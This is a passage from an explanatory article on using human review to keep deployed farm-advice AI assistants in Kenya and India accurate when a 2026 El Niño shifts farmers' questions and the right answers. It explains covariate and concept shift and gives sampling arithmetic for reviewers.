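# Updating deployed AI assistants through human review when real-world conditions change

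## What a deployed assistant is, and how a feedback loop updates it

In human review of a deployed AI assistant, knowledgeable people read some of the assistant's answers after users have received them, record what is wrong, and use those records to change the assistant. Customer-support firms and the makers of general chatbots use versions of this practice. It is most needed where the right answer to an ordinary question can change faster than the assistant does. For example, a farmer can lose her seed this year by following a planting date that suited last year's rains.

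### What stays fixed and what can change

A deployed assistant is a language-model system that answers real users' questions, together with the documents, data feeds and instructions it uses. The language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text how to write plausible replies. What it learned is stored in its parameters, a very long list of numbers set during training. Answering questions doesn't change these numbers, so a farmer who reports a flooded field gains nothing from earlier farmers' reports unless somebody intervenes. The training text also stops at some date, called the training cut-off, and the model has no record of anything later. It will still write fluently about a later season, often as though that season were like the earlier ones.

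Developers can change the parameters by further training, or fine-tuning, but they have to collect examples, run the training and check the result. *Cultivating the Future*, an undated account by Digital Green, the non-profit that runs the farm assistant FarmerChat, describes fine-tuning GPT-4o Mini, a small model that OpenAI released in July 2024. The model cannot contain information about the rains of 2026 unless Digital Green has since trained it on that information.

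A deployed assistant has parts outside the model that developers can change within a day. The knowledge base is the collection of documents the assistant searches before it answers. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds relevant passages in that collection and the model writes its answer from them, so editing a document can change the next answer without any training. Data feeds supply outside figures such as weather forecasts and market prices. Instructions are text the developer adds before every question, such as a direction to give quantities in local units. Not all of these parts are updated daily in practice. A weather feed updates automatically, but a planting guide stays the same until somebody edits it.

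### One question from Embu

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes a worked example, the AIEP Initiative, in which five groups of organisations built prototype farm assistants for Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar between late 2023 and early 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the initiative and GIZ, the German development agency, ran it. Most of the named authors work for one or the other, so this is the developers' and funders' own account.

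Their example is an imagined bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, where the rain has not come as it usually does at this time of year. She calls the service, hears a short introduction, and asks in Swahili when she should plant her beans. Speech-recognition software transcribes the recording, and a translation model puts the text into English. A sorting module then classifies the question as one about beans that needs weather information, and requests a forecast from an outside provider. The system finds the matching passages in the knowledge base, in this case planting advice and calendars for beans in Kenya, and the language model composes a reply from the question, the forecast and these passages. Translation and speech software convert the reply into spoken Swahili, and the farmer hears it five to eight seconds after she asked. This is fast by the initiative's standards, since one group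 had to cut its average delay by a factor of 25 to get just below ten seconds.

Her answer relies on a forecast and a calendar, which go out of date at different speeds. The forecast is fresh, but the calendar comes from a collection of dozens to more than a hundred sources that staff have to check and maintain largely by hand. Many of these sources are manuals from bodies such as KALRO, Kenya's agricultural research organisation. RAG gives developers more control over what the model reads, but Collis and colleagues warn that it is not a complete safeguard, because the search can fetch the wrong passage and the model can still invent things.

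In Kenya in 2026, the forecast could easily have differed from what the calendar suggested. In July the government was dealing with crop damage from below-average rain while preparing for El Niño rains later in the year, according to allAfrica's *Kindiki Assures Kenyans of Food Security Measures Amid Poor Rains* (2026). By 19 October the outlook had changed. Capital FM's *Kenya braces for El Niño rains* lists Embu among the counties where meteorologists expected rain in the coming week, and the regional climate centre expected the season to be wetter than normal. In November, Samuel Munyiri, an agronomist at Osho Chemical Industries, advised farmers to plant beans, potatoes and cabbages when they expect the heavy rain to subside, according to Boston 25 News' *Kenyan farmers adopt new techniques to curb erosion during heavy rains* (2026).

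Munyiri was speaking generally, not about Embu, but his advice changes the answer to the bean farmer's question. Before the rain starts, she needs to know when it will come, but once it is heavy, she needs to know when it will ease. An assistant that combined a forecast of plentiful rain with a calendar that ties bean planting to the onset of the rains might well tell her to plant immediately. When the right answer to a question changes but its wording does not, the change is called concept shift.

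### The 2026 El Niño and the assistants in use during it

El Niño is a recurrent warming of the central and eastern tropical Pacific that disturbs rainfall across much of the world. A climate shock is a drought, flood, heatwave, storm or failed rainy season that takes conditions outside what local advice assumes, and the current El Niño is a very large one. *Record-breaking El Niño set to continue until at least March 2027* (2026), a 3 December press release from the UN's World Meteorological Organization (WMO), ranks it as the strongest since modern records began in 1950. WMO's *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* (2026) puts the chance that it will persist at nearly 100% for January to March 2027, 90% for February to April and 80% for March to May. WMO also warned that it could push a further 49 million people into acute food insecurity by the end of 2027, according to allAfrica's *Supersized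 El Niño to Persist Into 2027, Prolonging Extreme Weather Risk* (2026).

American forecasters had been more guarded three weeks earlier. The Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO Diagnostic Discussion* (2026), dated 12 November, gave a chance of about 60% that the event would be the strongest since 1950. It added that even a very strong El Niño makes the usual local effects more likely but doesn't guarantee them. For an assistant, this caution matters more than whether the event sets a record. Capital FM reports that a Kenyan meteorological official told a meeting in Narok that the season would depend mainly on a separate temperature pattern in the Indian Ocean. A rule such as "El Niño, therefore heavy rain" would therefore be a poor guide to any one district.

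The same event also calls for opposite advice in different countries. While Kenyan farmers were digging trenches against erosion, agriculture officials in the Philippines were urging farmers to plant early-maturing rice at the far end of irrigation canals, and mung beans, sweet potatoes or peanuts where water is short (Daily Tribune, 2026, *DA scrambles to prepare farmers on incoming Super El Niño*). In India, the weather service forecast that the monsoon could bring the lowest rainfall in 11 years (Gupta, 2026, *Agriculture needs dual approach to tackle El Nino, build climate resilience*).

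Indian farmers already had several AI assistants on their phones that monsoon. SukhaRakshak AI, a drought-advice system from the International Water Management Institute (IWMI), runs on Google's Gemini model and covers 22 Indian languages. According to the institute's own account in Down To Earth, *Putting farmers first*, it combines forecasts and satellite data with digitised contingency plans. Giriraj Amarnath, who leads a research group at IWMI, wrote in Down To Earth that he took the app to Sambar, a village in a drought-prone part of Maharashtra, when the rains were late. The app was warning of a two-month dry spell that would hit soybean during flowering. One farmer told him he would switch from soybean to a short-duration cotton, and another said he would plant pigeon pea. Amarnath is a developer writing about his own product, with four farmers and no harvest yet, but his account does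 show that a family's main crop for the season can depend on an answer based on a forecast. He planned to gather regular feedback from the field in the following weeks.

MahaVISTAAR, the Maharashtra government's assistant, is far larger. In February, the state's chief minister said that three million farmers had accessed it, according to The Hawk's *Maharashtra 1st state to host AI conference for agriculture* (2026). His agriculture minister spoke of three million downloads, which is a looser measure of use. The government launched a telephone version at the same event. The Marathi newspaper Sakal (2026) describes standard cultivation practices for each crop alongside live local weather. As in Embu, a current forecast appears next to guidance written for a standard season. The national government opened a counterpart, Bharat-VISTAAR, the same month, with a 24-hour phone line, according to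 The Indian Express' *Bharat-VISTAAR, offering farmers crop support in their languages, goes live today*.

Digital Green says FarmerChat has over a million users across India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Brazil, but The Better India's *A Farmer's Mango Saplings Were Dying* gives the same figure for India alone. Digital Green also cites a 2025 study in which 70% of farmers said they had applied FarmerChat's recommendations within 30 days. If that is right, farmers act on the assistant's wrong advice about as quickly as on its good advice.

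### The loop in five steps

Catching such mistakes and removing their cause takes a feedback loop, which has five steps.

1. Notice. A user, a member of staff or a monitoring program picks out a question or answer that needs attention and raises a flag, which is a record of the case with the reason for concern.
2. Review. A reviewer, meaning a person with relevant knowledge such as an agronomist, reads the answer against present conditions, decides whether it was wrong, and says what a right one would have been.
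3. Diagnose. The team finds the part of the system that produced the error and asks whether the error will recur. A repeatable way of giving wrong, harmful or useless answers is a failure mode.
4. Change. Somebody edits the part at fault: a document, a feed, an instruction or, more slowly, the model's parameters.
5. Test and release. The team runs the altered assistant on questions for which experts have verified the answers (golden answers), checks that the update has not spoiled answers that were right before (a regression test), and only then puts the new version in front of users.

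Suppose an assistant tells an Embu farmer to "plant now" at the start of three weeks of downpour. A field officer flags the answer, and an agronomist reviews it and writes that she should wait. Diagnosis is easier with RAG than with a model alone because the system can keep a record of the passages it retrieved. Here, the team uses that record to trace the answer to a calendar that assumes ordinary rains. The team adds an instruction to advise waiting to plant beans when the forecast shows prolonged heavy rain. They then need to test the instruction, because a careless version that covered all crops would also delay cereals, which Munyiri says generally cope with prolonged rain better than pulses do.

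If the team doesn't diagnose an error, it may fix the wrong thing. Collis and colleagues describe a Hindi speaker who said "mushraum", meaning mushroom. The speech software transcribed this as a similar-sounding word, which the translation model rendered as "mosquitoes", so the search returned irrelevant material. To a reviewer, the problem looks like missing information about mushrooms, but improving the mushroom guide would not correct the error.

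Collis and colleagues recommend releasing a service early so that user feedback can shape it, and monitoring it to find the sources of errors. They do not set out a routine for agronomists to review live answers after release, so the five steps describe how such a loop works in general, not what the AIEP prototypes do.

### Approval in advance, and users' ratings

Two other arrangements are also called human feedback. In one, a person approves each answer before the user receives it. A hypothetical service that receives 10,000 farm questions a day might instead employ ten reviewers, who check 40 answers each. They read 400 answers, or 4% of the total, and the other 9,600 are never reviewed. At the same pace, the service would need 250 reviewers to approve every answer in advance. Each review takes twelve minutes in an eight-hour day, so callers who now wait seconds would wait at least twelve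 minutes.

Approving each reply before it is sent protects the person asking, which the feedback loop cannot do. The first farmer given a bad planting date keeps it unless someone calls her back. However, if 300 of the day's questions are about when to plant beans, one corrected calendar can change the answer to all 300, even though a random 4% check covers only about 12 of them. A wrong correction would affect just as many answers, which is the best argument for testing corrections before release. The Better India writes that agronomists validate FarmerChat's advice, but it cannot mean that they approve each reply, because the same article says replies arrive within seconds. They must be checking the source material, or answers after they are sent.

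In the other arrangement, users give their own rating, either a thumbs-up or a score. Ratings are easy to collect in large numbers, but they measure only satisfaction. The AIEP prototypes did well on satisfaction. The research firm 60 Decibels asked more than 800 farmers, 38% of them women, how likely they were to recommend the service on a scale from 0 to 10. The share answering 9 or 10, minus the share answering 6 or below, averaged 60 points. The firm's benchmarks for digital farm services are 46 worldwide, 40 in Bihar and 26 in Kenya. But a third of the farmers said the information was not easy to understand. The true share among smallholders is probably higher, because 30% of those surveyed had a university, polytechnic or similar qualification, and less educated farmers reported more difficulty. Half of the farmers who had not acted on the advice said they lacked money or could not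 get the inputs.

These are useful things to know, and a farmer is the best judge of most of them, but on the day she hears a planting date she is a poor judge of whether it is right. The survey collected opinions, not harvest data, and Collis and colleagues list the effect on yields as future work. A reviewer can use a low score to decide where to look, but a high score from a farmer who has just planted into three weeks of rain is not evidence of how her beans will do.

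## What a climate shock changes in the questions and in the right answers

When the rains fail in a district, farmers start asking a farm assistant about things they seldom raised before, such as replanting and fodder. They also keep asking their usual questions, some of which now need different answers. A team that treats these two changes as one problem can lose the weeks in which farmers are deciding what to plant. For example, it may write a good guide to replanting but leave the assistant giving dates from the old planting calendar, which no longer suit the season.

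### Two probabilities

P(question) is a question's share of an assistant's traffic. If 300 of a day's 10,000 questions ask when to plant beans, P(when to plant beans) is 0.03. P(right answer | question), where the bar means "given", is the chance that a particular answer is right for a farmer who has asked that question. This is a probability because two farmers can ask the same question and need different advice, for example if only one has irrigation. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the next user will ask that question and need that answer.

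In covariate shift, P(question) changes while P(right answer | question) stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input.) In concept shift, P(right answer | question) changes, as with the bean farmer's question in Embu. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, defines concept shift the same way and also calls it "concept drift". A drought usually causes both covariate shift and concept shift.

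According to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), another survey, language models cope fairly well with mild covariate shift (a change in the questions) because their training text is so varied, but their performance can drop abruptly when users switch to another language or to specialised jargon. Concept shift (a change in the right answers) may require further training on new examples or, if the assistant uses a knowledge base, only an edited document.

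Customer support has the same problem in an easier form. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a support system at Airbnb, where product features and policies keep changing. After a policy change, a guest may still ask whether she can cancel for a full refund, but the right answer may change. The company writes the policy and knows when it takes effect, whereas nobody tells a farm service when its planting calendar has become wrong.

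### Rare, new and newly wrong

A wrong answer about flooded maize can arise in three ways. Farmers may have always asked a few such questions each month and the assistant always answered them badly, in which case the flood has only made a rare question common. The question may be a new query type that nobody had asked before. Or the question may have been common and the answer right until the flood made it wrong.

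Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, turned almost the same distinction into arithmetic. Their method splits the rise in a model's error between an old and a new setting into three parts. It relies on a "shared mix", a weighted sample of the inputs that are common in both settings. Let E(mix, answers) be the error rate when the questions come from one mix and an examiner grades them by one period's right answers. Then the rise in error, E(new mix, new answers) − E(old mix, old answers), is the sum of:

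- E(shared mix, old answers) − E(old mix, old answers), the part due to hard questions that already existed and have become more frequent;
- E(shared mix, new answers) − E(shared mix, old answers), the part due to changes in the right answers;
- E(new mix, new answers) − E(shared mix, new answers), the part due to questions that were infrequent or absent before.

The middle terms cancel, so the parts add up to the total drop in accuracy. Cai and colleagues' running example is a model that predicts whether people have jobs. It was trained on census data from West Virginia, and its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. If Maryland just has more of the kinds of people for whom the model was already less accurate, its developers can give those people more weight in training. If similar people have different chances of having a job in the two states, the developers need new data from Maryland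 or more information about each person. If Maryland has groups that West Virginia lacks, they need to survey those groups.

Cai and colleagues warn that the line between the two parts that concern the mix of questions can be somewhat arbitrary. They tested the method on census tables and satellite images, not on conversations. To use it, a farm service would need reviewed answers from before and during the drought, and few of the earlier reviews would concern drought. The distinction is still useful to a reviewer who has no such figures, who can often tell from old logs whether a question is rare or new and can check the answers in those logs to see whether a current error is an old one.

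New questions need a category of their own because the old data contain no answers to them, so it makes no sense to ask how far the right answers have moved. P(right answer | question) is the probability of the question and the answer occurring together, divided by the probability of the question. If nobody ever asked the question, this is zero divided by zero. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove more generally that when some new inputs lie outside the range of the old ones, the usual measure of concept shift can take any value.

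Chen and Xia get around this by comparing similar inputs. Their method uses a technique called optimal transport to pair new inputs with old ones so that the distances within pairs are small, then measures how far the right answers differ within each pair. For example, a question about planting beans in the silt left by a flood might be paired with an old question about which soils suit beans. The comparison is only as good as the measure of distance, because similarly worded questions can involve very different agronomy. Chen and Xia tested their method on enzyme data and images, where this particular danger does not arise.

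### Three cases that strain the definitions

The following cases are invented, but a farm service could meet all of them in one season.

Suppose a farmer asks "When should I plant?" in the last week of October. The right answer is "now" in a normal year, when the rain has come, and "wait" in a year when the rain is late. Farmers ask this every October, so P(question) may not change at all even though the right answer does, which is the simplest form of concept shift. An assistant that replied "once the rain has wetted the soil to the depth of your hand" would have been right in both years, unlike one that named a week. Even the answer based on soil moisture fails in a year when a single storm wets the soil and three dry weeks follow.

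The second farmer lives in the highlands, where an unusually warm season has brought a caterpillar that normally stays in the lowlands. If she knows its name and asks how to kill it, her question is new to the highland office but only rare for the national service, which gets it from lowland farmers every year and already has a good answer in its knowledge base. It is therefore worth searching every district's records before labelling a question as new. Her neighbour doesn't recognise the caterpillar and asks what is making holes in her maize leaves. Highland farmers have always asked that, but the cause used to be a different insect, so the right answer has changed (concept shift).

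In the third case, a farmer asks which bean to plant in a dry season, and the assistant recommends a drought-tolerant variety that has sold out. The agronomy is the same as last year. Whether the right answer has changed depends on whether "right" means the best variety or the best variety she can buy this week. The second meaning is more useful to her because she can't plant seed she can't buy. Under that meaning, the change is concept shift, and a single delivery can reverse it. An agronomist who reviews the answer without knowing what the shops have in stock will mark it correct.

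### What the words of a question leave out

In the planting case and the seed case, the farmer's words are the same before and after the change, so an assistant that receives only the text has no basis for answering differently. To test this problem in *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) collected questions whose answers depend on when or where a person asks them, such as how many seasons a television series has run, and recorded the answers for different dates and places. They found that roughly 16.5% of the questions in one widely used collection depended on context in this way. Their simplest remedy was to add a phrase such as "as of 2017" or "in Tokyo" to the question. The systems they tested are long obsolete, but a current model, too, can use only the context that somebody supplies.

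An older name for the missing information is "hidden context". In *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, Widmer and Kubat use it for circumstances that change the right rule without appearing in the data. They give the example of weather prediction rules, which can vary radically with the season. They also point out that old contexts come back. Another late-rain year will come eventually, so advice written for this one is worth storing with a note of the conditions it suits.

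An invented example shows why it helps to record whether a farmer's rain has arrived. Suppose that 95% of farmers whose rain has not arrived should wait before planting, and that 5% of those whose rain has arrived should also wait because their fields are waterlogged. In the last week of October in a normal year, the rain has reached 90% of the farmers who ask, so the share who should wait is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 14%. In a late year, the rain has reached only 20% of them, so the share is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.95, or 77%.

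If a team stores only the question, the usual right answer seems to have flipped from "plant" to "wait" for no visible reason. If it also stores whether rain has reached each farmer, the team can see that the right answer is still "plant" for farmers who have had rain and "wait" for those who haven't. Only the number of farmers in each group has changed, so the concept shift has become covariate shift. Cai and colleagues suggest looking for further variables like this one, which make the relation between input and outcome stable again. For a farm assistant, the obvious ones are date, place and weather. The date is easy to record, the place has to come from the farmer or her registration, and the weather usually comes from a data feed.

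This has limits. A season wetter than any on record is a new input, and the old data doesn't define the right answers for it, however carefully the service logs the season. The feed can also fail.

A seasonal forecast gives the chances that the coming months will be wetter or drier than usual. Suppose that forecasts favouring a wet season have been right seven times in ten, but that under this year's unusual ocean conditions they would be right only four times in ten. The farmer's question is the same, and the guide to planting in a wet season is still correct, so editing the guide would not fix the problem. But the advice to follow it whenever the forecast favours a wet season has become poor. Because the forecast is part of what the assistant reads, P(right answer | question, forecast) has changed. This is concept shift, and it has come through the feed that was supposed to remove it. Cai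 and colleagues list changes in measurement error among the causes of such shifts.

A forecast that has lost its skill is also hard to recognise. A program can tell from the date on a file that a feed has stopped refreshing. But when a sound forecast gives a 70% chance of a wet season, the season should still turn out not to be wet three times in ten. If seasons are independent, two such misses in a row would happen 9% of the time. One miss is therefore weak evidence against the feed, although it may be reason enough for the assistant to give the odds instead of an unqualified prediction.

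### What an average hides

The hypothetical service described earlier receives 10,000 questions a day. A climate shock raises the share of questions about drought or flood damage from 0.5% to 20%. Both before and during the shock, the assistant correctly answers half of the drought and flood questions and 90% of all others.

| | Before the shock | During the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Shock questions a day | 50 | 2,000 |
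| Wrong answers to shock questions | 25 | 1,000 |
| Wrong answers to other questions | 995 | 800 |
| All wrong answers | 1,020 | 1,800 |
| Average accuracy | 89.8% | 82% |

Average accuracy falls by less than eight points, which a manager might put down to a poor week. But the number of wrong answers to shock questions rises fortyfold, and the people who receive them may be about to spend their last money on seed. Covariate shift alone causes both changes, since the assistant is no worse at answering any type of question than it was before.

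Earlier in the shock, the average is even less informative. When shock questions reach 3% of traffic, the service answers 150 of them wrongly each day, six times the old number, but average accuracy is 88.8%, only one point lower than before. Reviewers who check 400 random answers will typically misjudge the average by about 1.6 points by chance. They can't see a one-point drop in a day's sample, though statistical monitors that track the questions themselves may detect the shift in questions.

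Concept shift can also be hard to see in the service's average accuracy. Suppose the late rains also reduce the share of right answers to bean growers' 300 daily questions about when to plant from 90% to 10%. That adds 240 wrong answers a day, but the average falls only 2.4 points, from 82% to 79.6%.

The remedy is to measure groups separately. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a procedure that splits a change in average performance into the parts caused by covariate shift and by a shift in outcomes, then searches for subgroups where either has greatly reduced performance. An expert must first choose the minimum subgroup size and the minimum performance loss to search for. If the minimum size were 5% of traffic, the search would miss the bean growers, who make up 3%. A lower minimum would include them, but a day's random check contains only about a dozen answers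 to bean growers, so the results could easily be misleading.

### Shift measured in general chatbots

Evidence on how much users' questions change comes from general chatbots, not farm services. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used WildChat, a collection of conversations that people shared in exchange for free access to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They kept the first message and reply from each of 479,000 conversations classified as English, and grouped them by time, type of user and place.

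The comparison between groups used MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when collections of text are more similar. Random samples of the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other. Messages from earlier and later periods scored 0.54 on average, those from different types of user 0.61, and those from different places only 0.05.

They then tested whether the differences affect how well a model replies. For each comparison, they fine-tuned one fairly small model on messages from one group and another on messages from the group used for the test. Both models answered the same test messages, and GPT-4o, a larger model, judged which reply was better. The experiment covered 192 such pairings and 81 trained models. On average, GPT-4o preferred the model trained on the test group's messages 73% of the time.

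That figure is the share of head-to-head comparisons lost to a better-matched model. It doesn't measure a fall in accuracy, because a reply can lose a comparison and still be correct. It also averages very different results. When the mismatch was between types of user or between places, the mismatched model lost about 88% of comparisons and won 1% or 2%. When the mismatch was only in time, it lost 44% and won 37%, and most of the rest were ties.

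The design of the time comparison made it a milder test. The model with older data learned from messages up to a certain month, and the other learned from a sample running from the beginning up to the test month, so much of their training data came from the same period. This overlap may be why performance dropped much less over time than between types of user, even though the questions shifted slightly more over time, as measured by MAUVE. A distance score between two sets of questions is evidently a poor guide to how much an assistant's performance will drop. In the comparison between places, one of the example messages from Paris is in French despite the English filter, so language may account for part of that gap.

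Seegmiller and Preum also read 90 pairs of messages. The later messages tended to be longer and include more formatting instructions. In one pair, the earlier user asks for sentences containing the word "impartial", while the later one asks for detailed prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. The second request looks like a new type of query, although we can't tell from one pair whether anyone had made such a request before.

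For a farm service, the results suggest that an assistant fine-tuned on one region's questions may serve another region badly, and that last year's questions prepare it better than another region's. The experiment did not test concept shift, because it varied the questions and the judge compared the replies without any record of whether a right answer had changed.

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) introduces Daily Oracle, a benchmark that tracks how accurately language models answer questions about the news over time. Each day, a language model writes questions from newly published articles, such as one about the starting price of a new Google phone, and other models answer them without seeing the articles. The published results cover 31,510 questions from January 2020 to December 2024. Over that period, average accuracy fell from 64.68% to 50.74% on true-or-false questions,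 close to the 50% expected from guessing, and from 58.30% to 51.69% on multiple-choice questions with four options.

Dai and colleagues report these declines as 21.55% and 11.33%, measured relative to the starting level. In percentage points, the falls are about 14 and 7. Some of the drop reflects refusals, which counted as wrong. Two of the eight models fell below 50% on true-or-false questions because they increasingly declined to answer.

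Letting the models search recent news articles raised their accuracy but did not stop the decline, which resumed soon after the date of the latest article they could reach. Giving a model articles older than its training cut-off could make its answers worse than giving it none. In the easiest test, Dai and colleagues gave each model the article containing the answer. Accuracy approached 90%, but most models were still less accurate on newer questions. The researchers attribute this to an outdated understanding of the articles' language and the world they describe, which retrieval does not fix.

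The models in this test date from 2024 or earlier, and the size of the decline may differ in current models. Most of the questions also asked for predictions of events, which is harder than reading a current planting guide. Because the test uses new questions each day, it cannot separate changes in the answers from changes in the questions. The finding about old articles bears most directly on farm advice, since a planting guide written for a normal season would also be out of date after a climate shock.

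### Sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic was a sudden shock for an older system, the Epic Sepsis Model. It scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. It was a statistical formula with fixed coefficients, not a language model, so it could not adapt to a new disease. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts from November 2019 to April 2020.

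In the three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, an average of 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) set off an alert each day. In the three weeks after, the average was 1,363 of 6,634 (21%). The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, less than a month after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported getting too many.

The percentage rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the patients who remained were sicker. But cancellations alone cannot increase the number of alerts. If the hospitals had lost only patients who never set off an alert, the same 953 alerts would have come from 6,634 patients, or about 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from a change in who was arriving or how ill they were.

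This much is covariate shift. There may also have been concept shift, because hospitals had designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infection, and the same score in a patient with COVID-19 could call for different treatment. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were accurate, so their figures cannot show whether concept shift occurred. Michigan acted on the nurses' reports without waiting to find out.

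*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that in November 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which learns from each hospital's data. A later study of 227,091 hospital stays, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that the second version still varied widely in performance between institutions and produced many alerts for patients without sepsis. The study recommends that hospitals test the model on their own patients and have a way to silence alerts.

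## How new kinds of question are noticed

Nurses were on the wards when the University of Michigan's sepsis alerts went off, and the university learned from them that the alerts had become a problem. A farm service has no staff in the field when its answer arrives, so it has to rely on evidence such as ratings, complaints, repeated questions and searches that found nothing. Most of this evidence can show that farmers have started asking about different things (covariate shift), but very little of it shows that the answer to an old question has become wrong (concept shift).

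### Where flags come from

| Source of flags | New or more frequent questions | Old question, new right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings and complaints | Caught if the answer is plainly useless | Usually missed until the damage shows |
| Handovers to a person | Caught if the assistant declines or the user asks for help | Missed if the answer sounds confident |
| Searches that find no document | Caught if nothing similar is on file | Missed, because the old document still matches |
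| Reviewers' notes on a sample of answers | Caught if the sample includes the question | Caught if the reviewer knows present conditions |
| Automatic monitors of the questions | Caught, if enough people ask | Missed, unless users also change what they write |

Ratings depend on users giving them. Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues (2024), in *Farmer.Chat*, describe thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, a star rating for problems such as incomplete or irrelevant answers, and a comment box. All but one of them worked for Digital Green, the chatbot's developer, and they presented these features as part of a cycle of continuous improvement. But High, Singh and Nemes (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Extension*, report that few farmers used FarmerChat's feedback feature and that the open-ended comments were hard to interpret. Namita Singh of Digital Green co-wrote both works, so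 the developer itself is acknowledging these problems.

Digital Green learned from the few early comments that some answers were too technical and that others recommended products farmers couldn't buy. It then searched the questions in its logs for needs that users had not reported. It now uses the results to help agriculture departments decide which advice to write, for example on the pests and diseases that dominate farmers' questions.

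Other farming software also receives too little feedback. *Towards Crowd-Based Requirements Engineering for Digital Farming (CrowdRE4DF)* (2024) found too little online feedback on farming apps to classify it automatically, and suggests that giving feedback may not fit into a farmer's working day. Farmers who tried a tool for recording spoken comments preferred it to writing. The tool was meant for situations such as driving a tractor, so this preference may not hold for smallholders, although many of them also find speaking easier than typing.

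Failed searches can be noticed without users reporting them. In FarmerChat's first year, the assistant answered about 75% of questions. Singh and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify the rest by cause. It attributed 66% to gaps in the knowledge base, 23% to questions unrelated to farming and 11% to crops the service did not cover. About one question in six therefore failed because the knowledge base lacked the information. Those questions can serve as a list of documents to write. The list would not have included the Embu farmer's question about when to plant beans, because the search finds a planting calendar for beans whether or not the calendar suits the season.

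Handovers are harder to interpret. An assistant may pass a question to an agricultural officer because the topic is new, or because the message was too short to understand. A flag that records only the handover doesn't show which reason applied, so the officer needs to add it. Airbnb's support agents do something similar when they report missing knowledge.

### What 400 reviews a day can find

Reviewers can catch concept shift only in the answers they read. If one query type makes up a share p of traffic, a randomly chosen answer has a probability of 1 − p of being about something else. The chance that reviewers see at least one answer of this type in n random answers is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table applies this formula to the hypothetical service with 10,000 questions a day and 400 random reviews.

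| Share of traffic | Questions a day | Chance of a sighting on a given day | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 98% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 33% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 4% | about 30,000 |

If reviewers read 400 randomly chosen questions a day, a type that makes up 0.1% of traffic has a 33% chance (1 − 0.999^400) of appearing in a given day's sample. Reaching a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 3,000 reviews, or seven and a half days. For a type that makes up 0.01% of traffic, reaching 95% takes about 75 days, by which time the planting season may be over.

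Another useful measure is how many farmers ask before a reviewer reads one of the answers. Reviewers read 4% of all answers, so the probability that they miss k in a row is 0.96^k, which falls below 5% when k reaches 74. If ten farmers a day ask about the caterpillar in their maize, reaching 74 takes just over a week. If the number asking doubles every day from ten, it takes just over three days. Random review therefore finds a fast-growing problem sooner, but roughly as many farmers will have received an unchecked answer. Doubling the number of reviews would reduce that number from 74 to 36.

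These figures are for reading one such answer. A reviewer who sees a single odd question among hundreds may not recognise it as the first of a new kind. A shared list of query types lets her check whether a colleague logged something similar last week.

Reviewers can also use the list to estimate how much traffic belongs to types of question they have not seen. The Good–Turing estimate of this share is the number of types that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by the sample size. If 12 types appear once each in 400 reviews, an estimated 3% of traffic (12/400) belongs to types absent from the sample.

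Suppose the reviewers set aside one of the 400 questions at random and check whether its type appears among the other 399. The type will be missing only if that question was the sole example of it, which is true of 12 of the 400, or 3%. The next question to arrive should therefore have about a 3% chance of belonging to a new type.

At this service, 3% is 300 questions a day. The estimate doesn't show what they are about, or whether they are 30 types with ten questions each or 300 types with one. They may not all be new, since last week's reviewers may have seen some of them. With only 12 single sightings, chance can easily move the estimate by a percentage point. The estimate also depends on how finely reviewers divide the types. Labelling everything about planting as "planting" would leave almost no single sightings, while giving every wording its own label would make nearly every question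 a single sighting. The estimate is most useful when tracked over time. If reviewers keep the same labels and the figure rises from 3% to 8% in two weeks, farmers have probably begun to ask about a wider range of things.

### Why some reviews must be random

Reading 400 random answers lets reviewers estimate how often the assistant is wrong overall and can help them find wrong answers that satisfied the farmer. Reviewers who read only the answers that users marked as bad can do neither, though they find errors more often. For example, if users give a thumbs-down to 200 answers a day and 120 of those are wrong, these reviewers find an error in 60% of the answers they read, a far higher rate than in a random sample.

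Now suppose they read all 200 disliked answers and 200 chosen at random from the remaining 9,800. They find 18 errors in the random batch. Each answer in that batch represents 49 answers, so the 18 errors represent about 882. Adding the 120 errors already found among the disliked answers gives roughly 1,000 wrong answers, or 10% of the day's traffic, and users had disliked about one in eight of them.

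After the late rains described earlier, the assistant gave bean growers wrong answers to 270 of their 300 daily questions about when to plant. If none of them complained, a review of disliked answers would miss all of these errors, while a random batch of 200 answers would include five or six every day. Random reviews also show whether a correction worked. Complaints are a less reliable measure because they could also fall if the assistant became more polite or dissatisfied farmers left.

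Targeted reviews remain the quickest way to collect examples of a known problem. The Good–Turing estimate and any figure for overall accuracy have to come from the randomly sampled part of the review, because a sample of complaints represents only the people who complain.

### Grouping every question

A program can group all the questions, including those no reviewer reads. The best-documented examples come from customer support. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (Pattnayak, Chowdhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Oracle, which sells cloud computing.

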